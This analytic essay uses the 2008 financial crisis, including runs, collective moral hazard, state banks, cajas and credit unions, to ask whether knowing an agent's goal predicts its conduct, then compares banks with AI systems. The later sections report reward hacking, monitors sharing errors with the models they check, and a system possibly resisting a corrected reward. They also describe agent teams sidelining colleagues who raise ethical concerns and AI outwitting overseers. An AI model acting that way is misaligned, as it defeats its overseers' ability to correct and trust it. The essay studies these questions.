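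A lender may withdraw its money from a bank it thinks is sound if it expects other lenders to withdraw theirs. Imagine a bank that owes $1 to each of 100 lenders. Its assets will pay $105 if it keeps them for a year, but only $80 if it sells them now. If ten lenders ask for their money, the bank sells an eighth of its assets to pay them and can still repay the other 90. If 30 lenders ask, it has to sell three-eighths. The rest will pay about $66, or 94 cents for each of the 70 lenders who stayed. Any lender that expects more than 16 lenders to withdraw therefore has reason to withdraw first.

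After Lehman failed in 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund could no longer repay its investors in full. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, people then withdrew money even from funds generally known to hold no Lehman debt, because they feared that other investors would get out before them.

But lenders had reason to worry before the panic. The World Economic Forum article *Two myths about the 2008 crisis* points out that by the summer of 2008 the International Monetary Fund was already predicting losses of hundreds of billions of dollars at American banks. Such losses make a run much easier to start. If the imaginary bank's assets were going to pay only $101 after a year, the remaining lenders would lose money as soon as four had left.

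### Why banks might prefer to fail together

Banks that expect to be rescued have another reason to behave alike. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer argued before the crisis that a government can let one bank fail, since healthy banks can take over its business, but will find it hard to refuse help when many fail at once. Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole later argued similarly that when many banks depend on short-term borrowing, the central bank has a strong reason to cut interest rates in a crisis, which makes it less risky for any one bank to do the same.

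For example, a bank may have to choose between mortgage securities, which its rivals hold, and an unrelated investment. Either gives it a 5% chance of failing. If it fails alone, its shareholders lose their entire $5 billion stake. If it fails alongside its rivals, a government rescue leaves them with $2 billion. The expected loss is $250 million with the unrelated investment and $150 million with mortgages, so copying its rivals saves shareholders $100 million on average. Economists call this incentive to copy rivals collective moral hazard. It differs from ordinary risk-shifting because it depends on what other banks do.

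There is some evidence that lenders relied on rescues. Michael Luciano, who managed the Reserve Primary Fund's investments, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that after the rescue of Bear Stearns he assumed the government would save Lehman or any other big investment bank. His assumption helps explain why the fund lent to Lehman in 2008, but it is not evidence that banks bought mortgage securities in 2005 so that they would fail together.

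The rescues were also bad for shareholders. According to CNNMoney, the government ended up owning a third of Citigroup, and the bank's shares fell to a few dollars each. An executive who expected this outcome would have had little reason to seek a rescue, although the bank's lenders might still have felt safe. The World Economic Forum article accepts that the biggest banks expected help, but argues that the main cause was a belief in housing that households, rating agencies and policymakers shared. Mortgage bankers bought homes for themselves too, which supports this view because they could not expect the government to rescue them as homeowners.

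### Rules that made each bank look safe

One person in a crowd can see better by standing on a box, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better. The fallacy of composition is the assumption that what works for each member of a group must work for the whole group. Miller (2019), in *The Financial Alchemy that Failed*, finds this mistake in both the banks' business model and the rules that governed them.

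The banks assumed that holding securities protected them from runs, because they could sell the securities if they lost their funding. If ten banks each hold $50 billion of mortgage securities, and outside investors can buy $60 billion a month, any one bank could sell its entire holding within a month. But the ten banks together hold $500 billion, so they can't all do this in the same month. UBS's traders and risk controllers assumed that the bank could sell its securities quickly, which would have been more reasonable if UBS had been the only seller.

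Miller cites economist Charles Goodhart's study of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation. Goodhart found that its members saw their job as improving risk management at individual banks, and left out the effects banks have on one another. A value-at-risk limit can protect a bank whose own traders make a bad bet, because the bank has to reduce its risk and other firms can buy what it sells. But when a shock hits every bank, the same limits require them all to sell.

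Goodhart thought the Basel Committee had been too ready to adopt the industry's way of thinking. Its Basel II rules let banks use their own risk models to set their capital. American officials estimated that this could reduce large banks' capital by 22%, though no American bank had fully adopted the most advanced methods before the crisis.

Miller describes a model by Aymans and colleagues in which this sort of system can crash even if nobody is dishonest and the assets never become riskier. The banks in the model judge risk from recent prices. During calm periods they conclude that assets are safe, borrow more and push prices up. Eventually prices fall, measured risk jumps and the banks all sell. Regulators can weaken this cycle by capping leverage regardless of measured risk, or by making banks build up extra equity in good times to use in bad ones.

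### Whether the collapse required a profit goal

The profit motive matters most in explaining the competition between lenders. In the prisoner's dilemma, each lender loosens its standards to earn more. A lender that mainly wanted market share might do the same, so loose lending alone does not show which goal a lender had.

Forced sales don't require a profit goal. A charity that owned $100 million of securities, owed $90 million and had promised its lenders to keep its assets at 10 times its equity would have to sell $9 million of securities after a loss of $1 million, just as a bank would. Runs don't require a profit goal either. Someone who withdraws their savings because they fear losing them may have no interest in earning a higher return.

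A profit-seeker with no limits on its borrowing might borrow more in a crisis. Adrian and Shin note that investors do this in a common economic model, because they expect high returns when prices are low. Someone who knew only that banks wanted profit might therefore have expected them to buy in late 2008. In Adrian and Shin's own model, the bank also wants profit, but its lenders fear that it will gamble with their money. They limit its borrowing to keep its chance of failure constant, so it has to shrink when risk rises. We need to know about the bank's lenders as well as its goal to predict what it will do.

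However, the pursuit of profit did affect how much banks had to sell. For a bank that wants to keep its leverage constant:

amount it must sell = (leverage − 1) × loss

To keep its leverage constant after losing $1 billion, a bank with leverage of 3 has to sell $2 billion of assets, while a bank with leverage of 30 has to sell $29 billion. Banks had borrowed heavily, in part to raise their return on equity, and the belief that mortgage securities were safe made this look prudent. Interaction between banks can explain how losses on American mortgages grew into a worldwide panic, but the banks would not have been so vulnerable to one another without high leverage and a shared mistake about housing.

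## Lenders with other goals, and profit-seeking banks that lost less

State-owned banks in Germany, savings banks in Spain and member-owned institutions in the United States all lost heavily on property, while some profit-seeking banks cut their mortgage risk in time. If the pursuit of profit had caused the banks' losses, lenders with other goals should mostly have avoided them, and profit-seeking ones should have fared about equally.

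A lender's owners and legal purpose don't determine what its staff try to achieve from day to day. A public bank that judges its managers by yearly profit may behave just like a private one.

### Germany's state-owned banks

The Landesbanken are regional banks that began by financing development in their home states and acting as central banks for local savings banks. By the 2000s they also competed with private banks for large international business. They held 21% of German banking assets but accounted for 43% of the write-downs that German banks reported between January 2007 and May 2008, according to *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009).

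Hau and Thum collected data on losses up to September 2008 for 25 of Germany's 29 largest banks. State-owned banks lost roughly two to three times as much as private banks of the same size. Taxpayers had to rescue four banks that the state wholly or partly owned.

The supervisory board of a German bank appoints and oversees its executives. Hau and Thum looked up the careers of 593 board members and found that the owners' representatives at state banks, many of them politicians or civil servants, knew much less about finance than their counterparts at private banks.

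| Owners' representatives with experience of | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 37% | 14% |
| Financial markets | 37% | 10% |
| American financial markets | 21% | 3% |

Banks whose boards had more financial experience lost less. A one-standard-deviation increase in that experience was associated with losses more than a third lower as a share of assets. Board members' education and general management experience had no statistically significant link with losses.

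State ownership might also have harmed these banks in ways unrelated to their boards. Hau and Thum considered whether state banks paid too little to attract good executives, but found that these banks paid only about 9.5% less. Weakness in their ordinary business is a more plausible explanation. From 1998 to 2006 they earned about €40,000 a year per employee, compared with €200,000 at private banks, though profits varied so much that this gap could be due to chance. A bank that earns little from ordinary lending may buy risky securities to raise its profits, even if its official purpose is regional development.

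Government guarantees may have encouraged this. They still covered money that the Landesbanken borrowed before July 2005 if it was due before 2015, so the banks had a reason to borrow cheaply while they could. Hau and Thum reply that state banks had lower leverage than private ones in 2006 and 2007. But a bank with lower leverage could still have put guaranteed money into American mortgages.

Hau and Thum tried to isolate the effect of competence by predicting each board's experience from state ownership and the share of political appointees, which a chief executive can't easily influence. Banks whose boards were predicted to have less experience still tended to have larger losses. This method works only if political control affects losses solely through the board's competence, but it could also affect them through weak business and guarantees. The private group also included the central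 banks of Germany's customer-owned cooperatives, so the study compares state banks with all others, not profit-seeking banks with the rest.

*Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) lists later studies, most of which also link directors' expertise with better results, though some found no clear effect. Hau, Radach and Thum concede that this isn't direct evidence of cause and effect.

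### Spain's savings banks

Spain's savings banks, called cajas, had little exposure to American mortgages, but they lent heavily into a housing boom at home. They had no legal owners, and any profits they paid out went to social causes. They nevertheless supplied 57% of the growth in lending for house purchases from 2000 to 2007, compared with 37% from commercial banks, according to *The 2008–14 banking crisis in Spain* (Baudino, Herrera and Restoy, 2023). Most cajas did badly. The whole Spanish banking crisis cost about €80 billion, and the state paid nearly three-quarters of that.

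The commercial banks were not cautious either. Their lending to property companies grew by almost 28% a year, compared with 31% at the cajas. But a commercial bank could sell new shares when it needed more equity, while a caja had to build up equity from its profits. The cajas' legal form may therefore have made them more fragile, whatever their goals.

The cajas' goal may also have been closer to an ordinary bank's than it sounds. Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, point out that a caja's governing body had to maximise long-term returns for its charitable foundation, much as a company's board might for shareholders. Making money for charity gives a lender the same reason to join a property boom as making money for dividends.

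The cajas all shared this mandate, so it can't explain why some did much better than others. In July 2009, the share of loans in trouble ranged from under 2% to over 7%, excluding one caja that the central bank had taken over. Cuñat and Garicano compared these figures with the backgrounds of the cajas' chairmen since 2001. The share averaged about 4%. It was about 1.0 percentage point lower where the chairman had postgraduate education and 1.2 points lower where the chairman had worked in banking. It was 0.8 points higher where the chairman had held public office, though the evidence for that link is weaker.

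In Andalusia, 2.9% of loans were in trouble at Unicaja, which an economist with a doctorate had run since 1991. The figure was 7.8% at nearby CajaSur, where the last three chairmen were Catholic priests.

Cajas with better-educated or more experienced chairmen earned more in 2006 and had fewer bad loans later. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that cajas with less qualified chairmen made a reasonable gamble that turned out badly. Very few Spanish loans went bad during the boom, as Santos (2014) notes, so such a gamble should have raised their earnings at the time. A gamble is a better explanation for the cajas whose chairmen had held public office, which earned more in 2006 and had more bad loans in 2009.

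Political influence on the rest of the board mattered less. The three Basque cajas had some of the most political boards in Spain but lent cautiously to property. Cuñat and Garicano conclude that the cajas needed professional managers more than they needed fewer politicians. With fewer than 40 cajas to study, they couldn't rule out that something else produced both weak chairmen and bad loans.

### Credit unions and the institutions that served them

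An American credit union is a non-profit lender owned by its members, who usually have something in common, such as an employer or a town. In 2007 ordinary credit unions kept their spare cash at 27 "corporate" credit unions, which they also owned. The corporate credit unions in turn kept theirs at another institution, US Central.

Five of these 28 institutions failed, and together they held 75% of the group's assets. GAO's *Earlier Actions Are Needed to Better Address Troubled Credit Unions* (2012), an audit for Congress, found that at the end of 2007 the five had between 31% and 74% of their assets in mortgage securities without government backing. Ten of the other 23 had between 1% and 19%, and the rest had none. NCUA (2022), the credit unions' regulator, put the final cost of the failures at $9.7 billion. WesCorp had the largest holding relative to its assets, and CU Times (2010) reported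 that its failure alone was expected to cost about $5.59 billion.

This comparison is cleaner than the German one because the corporates had the same kind of owners, the same regulator and similar business. They differed in how they competed. Michael Fryzel, then the regulator's chairman, told Congress in *H.R. 2351, The Credit Union Share Insurance Stabilization Act* (2009) that the regulator began letting corporates recruit members nationwide in 1998. WesCorp attracted members by paying higher dividends, which it funded by buying riskier mortgage securities with higher yields. Other corporates probably then pressed US Central to pay more, and it bought similar securities.

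No outside shareholders demanded these purchases. The members wanted higher dividends and could move their money to get them, and the managers judged how well they served members by the dividends they paid. The managers may also have thought the securities were safe, since 98% of the corporates' investments were still rated AA or higher in the summer of 2007.

Ordinary credit unions did much better. Between January 2008 and June 2011, 85 of about 8,100 failed, and those 85 had held less than 1% of credit unions' assets. GAO attributed most of these failures to poor management, with fraud or suspected fraud contributing to 29.

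Member ownership may have helped ordinary credit unions, but the corporates were also owned by their members. The two differed more obviously in what they did with their money. Ordinary credit unions lent to their own members, and according to Fryzel, fewer than 4% of their first mortgages were of the newer, riskier kinds. The corporates invested other institutions' spare cash, so buying securities was their normal business.

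### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had private shareholders and a public mission. They bought and guaranteed mortgages to keep money flowing to home buyers, and a 1992 law also set them goals for serving poorer borrowers and neighbourhoods. *Financial Crisis Primer* (Thomas, Hennessey and colleagues, 2010), written by the four Republicans on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, contrasts the two companies with ordinary investors, who simply maximise profit.

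The four argue that as the government raised its housing goals, the companies could satisfy everyone only by accepting riskier loans. Suppose 45 of every 100 loans a company buys count towards the goal, and the government raises the goal to 50%. The company could buy ten fewer of the other loans, leaving 45 out of 90, or ten more qualifying loans, making 55 out of 110. The first option shrinks the business, which goes against the company's mission and probably its shareholders' wishes. The second may mean lending to people the company would previously have turned down. On this account, the housing goal caused trouble because the company also wanted to keep growing.

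One of the four, Peter Wallison, went further in a separate dissent from the commission's report. *Sizing Up the FCIC Report Five Years Later* (Pollock, 2016) summarises his argument that too much government intervention badly distorted housing finance. In Wallison's view, the government lowered standards across the mortgage market by supporting weak loans through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If Wallison is right, the crisis is a poor example of what profit-seeking does, because public policy created much of the demand for bad loans.

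The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put more blame on weak regulation. They noted that Fannie Mae increased its exposure to risky loans as the housing market was peaking, and attributed this to its "quest for bigger market share, profits, and bonuses". The timing suggests that Fannie Mae was following private lenders into these loans rather than leading them.

Thomas and colleagues themselves give some evidence for the profit explanation. Investors assumed that the government would stand behind the two companies, so the companies could borrow cheaply and buy subprime securities that paid more than the borrowing cost. Some of these purchases counted towards the housing goals, but Thomas and colleagues say they were also largely made for this profit. A company seeking only profit might have bought many of the same securities.

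Housing goals also don't explain why Citigroup and UBS kept super-senior tranches, since the goals didn't apply to either bank. Wallison could answer that housing policy had helped create the bad loans behind those tranches, but the banks still chose to hold the tranches.

The other three Republicans, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, wrote a joint dissent that listed ten causes. They emphasised causes that several countries shared, such as cheap credit and banks that held similar risks with little equity. Spain's experience supports their view, because American housing policy can't explain why cajas lent so much to Spanish developers. But a list of ten causes is hard to test, since some combination of them will fit almost any failed bank.

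Holtz-Eakin later told a conference, whose proceedings Pollock edited, that the inquiry had changed his mind about the large banks. He had assumed that sophisticated firms checked the mortgages for themselves, but found that "they just took the ratings". His claim is about what the banks knew, and it could apply equally to WesCorp or a Landesbank.

### Profit-seeking banks that pulled back

In October 2006, JPMorgan Chase's consumer bank reported that more of its subprime borrowers were missing payments. The company's operating committee investigated and found that the bank's default rates were, if anything, lower than its competitors'. Other lenders therefore had the same problem, and securities made from their mortgages were probably at least as risky. The committee told the investment bank to get rid of its subprime exposure.

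Two months later, Goldman Sachs lost money on mortgage trades that its models had predicted would be profitable. Dan Sparks, who ran the mortgage desk, told top management. The chief financial officer and others promptly visited him and asked detailed questions, then decided to balance Goldman's bets on mortgages with bets against them. Thomas Stanton, the former commission staff member, described both episodes at the conference.

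Both banks could have made these decisions without caring any less about profit. For example, a mortgage position might earn $10 million if the housing market holds up and lose $200 million if the market crashes.

| Estimated chance of a crash | Expected profit | Best choice for a profit-seeking bank |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.7 million | Keep the position |
| 6% | −$2.6 million | Sell it |

Two banks with the same goal could disagree by only three percentage points and do opposite things.

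Information helped JPMorgan and Goldman, but other banks had it too. UBS's analysts warned about subprime loans while its traders bought more, and Washington Mutual's executives knew about fraud in their loan offices. JPMorgan and Goldman stand out because bad news quickly reached people who could change the firm's position, and those people investigated it. Stanton said that the unsuccessful firms "remained blissfully unaware as the crisis loomed". That describes Citigroup's chief executive reasonably well, but not Lehman's executives, who saw the risk figures and raised the limits.

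The judgement of the people who received the news must also have mattered. Hau and Thum quote the journalist Gillian Tett, who thought that Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, had learned to think in probabilities during his trading career, unlike Citigroup's Charles Prince, a lawyer. But Lehman's Richard Fuld had also been a trader, so a trading background can't be the whole explanation.

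Luck is harder to rule out. A bank that sold because it saw a 6% chance of a crash would have expected a 94% chance of regretting the sale. If house prices had kept rising until 2010, people might have blamed JPMorgan for giving up profitable business. We also notice these two retreats because they came shortly before a crash, and tend to forget banks that left the market too early or for mistaken reasons. Still, both banks were responding to specific losses or missed payments, so pure luck is unlikely.

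Like the other big investment banks, Goldman still had very little equity, so reducing its mortgage risk did not make it safe from a panic among its lenders.

### Separating the goal from the rest of the lender

An ideal experiment would take identical lenders and randomly assign each one either a profit goal or a different goal. Real lenders differ in more than their goals. The Landesbanken had government guarantees, the cajas couldn't issue ordinary shares, and credit unions lent mainly to their own members. Any of these differences, rather than a lender's goal, might explain its losses.

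There are also few cases, and they aren't independent. For example, five corporate credit unions failed, but three of them had placed at least 30% of their assets with US Central, so its failure contributed to theirs.

These cases still show that a lender could ruin itself on mortgages without profit-seeking shareholders, and that a lender with such shareholders could avoid ruin. But profit-seeking could have made heavy losses more likely, just as smoking makes lung cancer more likely even though some non-smokers get it and many smokers don't.

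Other firms' pursuit of profit may have hurt lenders that had different goals. WesCorp could buy subprime securities only because lenders and investment banks had made them to earn fees. This explanation doesn't work for Spain, where the cajas made their own bad loans.

The Landesbanken looked for higher yields, WesCorp for higher dividends and the cajas for money to give to their foundations. A defender of the single-goal account could therefore say that all these lenders were profit-maximisers, whatever their charters said. But counting every lender that wants more income as a profit-maximiser makes the account less useful. The corporate credit unions that bought no risky mortgage securities would also count, so the goal couldn't explain why WesCorp put 74% of its assets into such securities.

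## How far a bank resembles an AI system

Knowing that a lender wanted profit was not enough to predict whether it would buy risky mortgage securities. Knowing an AI system's goal may also not be enough to predict what it will do, but the crisis is evidence for this only if the system works enough like a bank.

### The parts side by side

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which they score what a system does and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function.

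| Bank | AI system | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate purpose | Stated objective | Both leave most situations uncovered | Staff bring goals of their own, while an AI system gets its goals from training |
| Pay | Training signal | Both reward what somebody can measure | Pay persuades a person, while training changes the system itself |
| Risk department | Monitoring | Both can miss errors that they share with whatever they check | Developers can run a system again and again, but a bank can't rerun 2006 |
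| Bankruptcy | Retraining or withdrawal | Both can end harmful conduct | Bankruptcy follows from losses, while developers can retrain a system for any reason |

The biggest difference is that a bank pays its staff to behave in a certain way, whereas an AI system is trained to. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each mortgage still wants the same things as before, and may go back to careful lending if the bonus ends. A trained system may keep behaving in the rewarded way when nobody is scoring it. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom* that the line between offering incentives and instilling goals isn't sharp, since parents and military leaders also instil goals in people. The more favourable ratings in the experiment with Indian loan officers suggest that pay can change people too.

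Promotion is a closer match for training. A bank that promotes the traders with the best records and dismisses the rest ends up with more of whatever behaviour produced those records, even if no individual trader changes how they trade. A bank can fill up this way with traders who sell insurance against a crash, because their records look good until a crash comes. Training could favour hidden risks in the same way if the situations in which developers score the system don't include disasters.

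UBS's risk controllers and traders both thought AAA-rated securities were safe. Similarly, an AI model that checks another's work may miss the same problems as the model it checks. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI models' errors become more alike as the models grow. Developers have the advantage of being able to test a system thousands of times in invented situations, but this helps only if they include the situation that matters. UBS's staff rejected their harsher stress scenarios as unrealistic.

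Bankruptcy is a poor match for retraining. It closes a company that can't pay its debts, whether or not anyone misbehaved, and the staff take their habits to other firms. Developers can retrain an AI system even while it is making money, and can restart a withdrawn one if they kept a copy. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes something closer to bankruptcy, in which AI systems would run companies. The law could dissolve these companies or confiscate their assets. This would deter only a system that aimed to keep its assets or its company. If such a company had limited liability and large debts, it would have the same reason to gamble as an indebted bank.

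### Gaps in contracts and in rewards

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who calls the problem of aligning AI "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". Investors can't write rules for every situation a manager will face, and programmers have the same problem with AI systems.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare AI reward functions to incomplete contracts. A complete contract would state what a worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting is costly, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points instead of finishing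 the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and social norms fill them. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room at a set price per box, and a vase later appears in the worker's path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks round it to avoid paying for the damage, losing future work or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. A fixed rule against breaking things would not solve this, since the boxes might contain urgent medical supplies, or the vase might be sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn, and to count that against an action.

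The mortgage crisis is a difficult case for this proposal. Bankers worked under courts, regulators and professional norms that they understood well. But norms can get worse, as they did when Washington Mutual gradually loosened its lending rules. An AI system that learned its norms from mortgage lenders in 2006 might have concluded that loose lending was acceptable.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield could reply that the failure lay in enforcement, since fraud was still illegal and most people would have condemned it. That is a fair answer, but it means that knowing a norm isn't enough to make people follow it. Current language models learn from human writing, so they can already explain why a worker should avoid the vase, but it is harder to make sure that they act accordingly.

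Workers also differ from AI systems in that they arrive with interests of their own, whereas an AI system has, in principle, only the goal its designer gives it. LaCroix (2026) makes the same distinction in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. A bank's staff could therefore have reasons to work against it from their first day. An AI system would come into conflict with its designer only if it ended up with the wrong goal, though the conflict could then be just as serious. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a powerful system might resist a corrected reward function and have to be "bought out", much as an employee with a generous contract wants compensation for giving it up.

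### Serving the operator and serving society

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, where it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation model keeps people on a social network but also makes them more politically polarised. The model is socially misaligned whether or not the developer cares about polarisation, and it is also directly misaligned if the developer is dismayed by it.

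Risk-shifting benefits a bank's owners at other people's expense, whereas UBS's purchases of super-senior tranches hurt both its owners and outsiders. People often treat these failures as the same when they discuss 2008. A bank that served its shareholders perfectly would have avoided UBS's losses, but it would still have gambled with its creditors' money.

Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into three steps. The operator has to work out the goal and convey it to the system, which then has to turn it into action. A bank can fail at any of them. Deutsche Bank's target for return on equity was a poor measure of what shareholders wanted. Washington Mutual's commissions rewarded loan officers for making many loans rather than good ones, and UBS misjudged which investments would make money. These failures roughly match the first three explanations of the banks' conduct. Interaction between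 banks doesn't fit the scheme, because every bank could get all three steps right and still have to sell when the others did.

A company can be socially aligned and still do some harm to others. A lender that wins customers from a rival hurts the rival, and most societies accept this. A bigger problem is that a society may have no consistent preferences to follow. In votes between pairs of options, a majority may prefer rescuing a failing bank to nationalising it, nationalising it to letting it close, and letting it close to rescuing it. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose holding AI systems only to preferences on which people generally agree.

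A worldwide panic would fail that standard, but the standard is of little help in judging the decisions that led to the panic. For example, Americans disagreed about how far lenders should go to help poorer people buy homes. LaCroix argues that because people's interests conflict, alignment depends on both engineering and institutions that decide whose interests count and let affected people object. Such institutions can also fail, as when Countrywide switched to a regulator that it had reason to think would be less intrusive.

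### What companies cannot do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that companies are poor models for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. Companies greatly outperform individuals at work they can divide up, but do little better than their best employee at work they can't. No single engineer could design an airliner as well as Boeing. But in 2010, the strongest player of the board game Go at a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world champion.

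Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, makes a similar argument about choosing the best of many ideas. If the quality of one person's idea averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 independent ideas averages about 115, the best of 100 about 125, and the best of 1,000 about 132. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less, and the company gains nothing unless its managers can recognise the best idea. Extra staff don't make a company react faster either. Nomura and Credit Suisse held long meetings about Archegos while quicker banks exited their positions.

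The people who run a company also limit what it will do. Yudkowsky points out that executives who had a rival assassinated would bear the legal risk themselves, while much of the benefit would go to the company. Even directors who accept terrible harm to outsiders would usually refuse a plan that killed the directors as well. An AI system might have no such reluctance. It might also think faster than people, run many cooperating copies of itself and improve itself.

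For these reasons, Yudkowsky warns against arguing that superintelligences will be no more dangerous than companies. The warning seems right, but banks can still be a useful comparison for less capable systems, because nothing that went wrong in 2008 required superhuman ability. A loan officer doesn't need to be especially clever to make reported income unreliable by telling applicants to write down $6,000, and an AI system of ordinary ability could do the same.

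Greater ability would have prevented some of the banks' failures but not others. If UBS could have combined everything its staff knew, it might have connected its analysts' warnings with its traders' purchases. But a more capable bank would have been just as willing to gamble at its creditors' expense, and probably better at it.

### Why companies have not already destroyed the world

A common argument for existential risk from AI is that highly capable systems will probably pursue goals, that these goals will probably differ from ours, and that even a small difference will be disastrous if the systems are powerful enough. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objects that the same reasoning applies to companies, which also pursue goals that don't match the public's and can do things that no individual can. If the argument were sound, we should expect companies to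 destroy humanity, but hardly anyone expects this.

Grace anticipates the reply that companies aren't so dangerous, because they consist of people or aren't clever or coherent enough. She answers that the argument about AI must then include those differences as conditions, so that it applies to AI systems and not to companies.

Grace is right that an imperfect goal doesn't lead to catastrophe by itself. Yudkowsky's list of differences suggests that the system must also be able to outwit everyone who might stop it. No bank could come close to doing this in 2008. Congress could spend $700 billion on a rescue, and regulators could seize Washington Mutual. A government might not be able to take similar steps against a system that was better than its officials at planning and persuasion. It is not known how capable a system would have to be, and the banks can't settle the question because none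 of them was capable enough.

Grace also doubts that useful AI systems have to be fixed-goal optimisers. She imagines a system made of a huge number of simple rules, which reliably tidies a house but never looks for strange new ways to do it. Buyers may prefer such systems, which she calls "weak pseudo-agents", because they have fewer dangerous side effects. A bank that buys AAA-rated securities because they fit its rules is a little like a weak pseudo-agent. But bankers also created new CDOs to buy the unsold pieces of old ones, which such a system would not have thought to do.

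### When a group counts as one agent

Some people object that only the individuals in a bank have beliefs and goals. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in a 2011 book that a group can be an agent in its own right. To be one, it has to form beliefs and goals, and act on its goals in light of its beliefs, with reasonable consistency. That consistency is hard for a group to achieve, even if every member is perfectly consistent.

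Suppose the three members of a bank's risk committee agree that the bank should sell its AAA-rated mortgage securities if and only if house prices are going to fall and a fall would damage those securities.

| | Will house prices fall? | Would a fall damage the securities? | Should the bank sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

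Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the rule that everyone accepted. List and Pettit had already proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent answers if it treats all members equally and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting on the first two questions and letting the answers decide the third. It will then sell, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to treat the group as an agent with views of its own, since nobody could work out its view on selling just by counting the members' opinions on that question.

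Managers run banks mostly by giving orders rather than holding votes, but a bank's departments can still contradict one another, much as the decisions of a voting group can. UBS's analysts and its CDO desk contradicted each other about subprime loans. JPMorgan's operating committee brought the evidence together and acted on it, so JPMorgan behaved more like a single agent than UBS did in handling these loans.

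The same difficulty can arise when developers divide a task among several AI agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely. Agents with narrow tasks ignored other agents who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them, much as AIG's mortgage insurers shut out the chief risk officer. Agents reviewing others' work tended to approve it without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

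With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. A team of AI agents can therefore behave worse than its members would alone, but this doesn't always happen.

### Whether cleverer systems are more coherent

If organisations and AI systems became more single-minded as they became more capable, the fixed-goal optimiser would be a better model of future AI than of any bank. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tested whether capability and single-mindedness rise together by surveying 14 scientists. Four of them listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations. A second group ranked the list by intelligence, and a third ranked it by coherence, which included how well one fixed goal could explain each entity's behaviour.

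Within each category, including organisations, the entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. However, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that internal rules might let an organisation pursue a goal more coherently than its members could alone.

The survey was a small pilot, and the scientists disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for incoherence. Someone who saw Goldman Sachs betting both on and against mortgages might have called the bank incoherent, even though it was deliberately reducing its risk.

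Less coherence also doesn't necessarily mean less danger. Sohl-Dickstein reasons that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An entity with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently therefore has an effectiveness of 30, compared with 8 for an entity with a capability of 10 that applies 80%.

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same tasks at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

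error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

| Forecasts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 15% | 15% | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% and 20% | 15% | 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 5% and 15% | 10% | 0 | 25 | 1 |

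In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy.

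Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal that developers didn't train the system to pursue. They add that a system could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that developers did train it for.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay, objects that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. It would rate a model that almost never makes a mistake as highly incoherent if its few mistakes varied, and a broken model that always gave the same answer as perfectly coherent. In a reply, the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, which was only how consistent a model's errors were across repeated attempts. The models tested also date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

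A consistent error is not enough to show that a system has the wrong goal. Many banks made the same mistake about AAA-rated mortgage securities, so by this measure their error was mostly bias. Yet at UBS the mistake seems to have come mainly from a false belief.

### What one crisis can show

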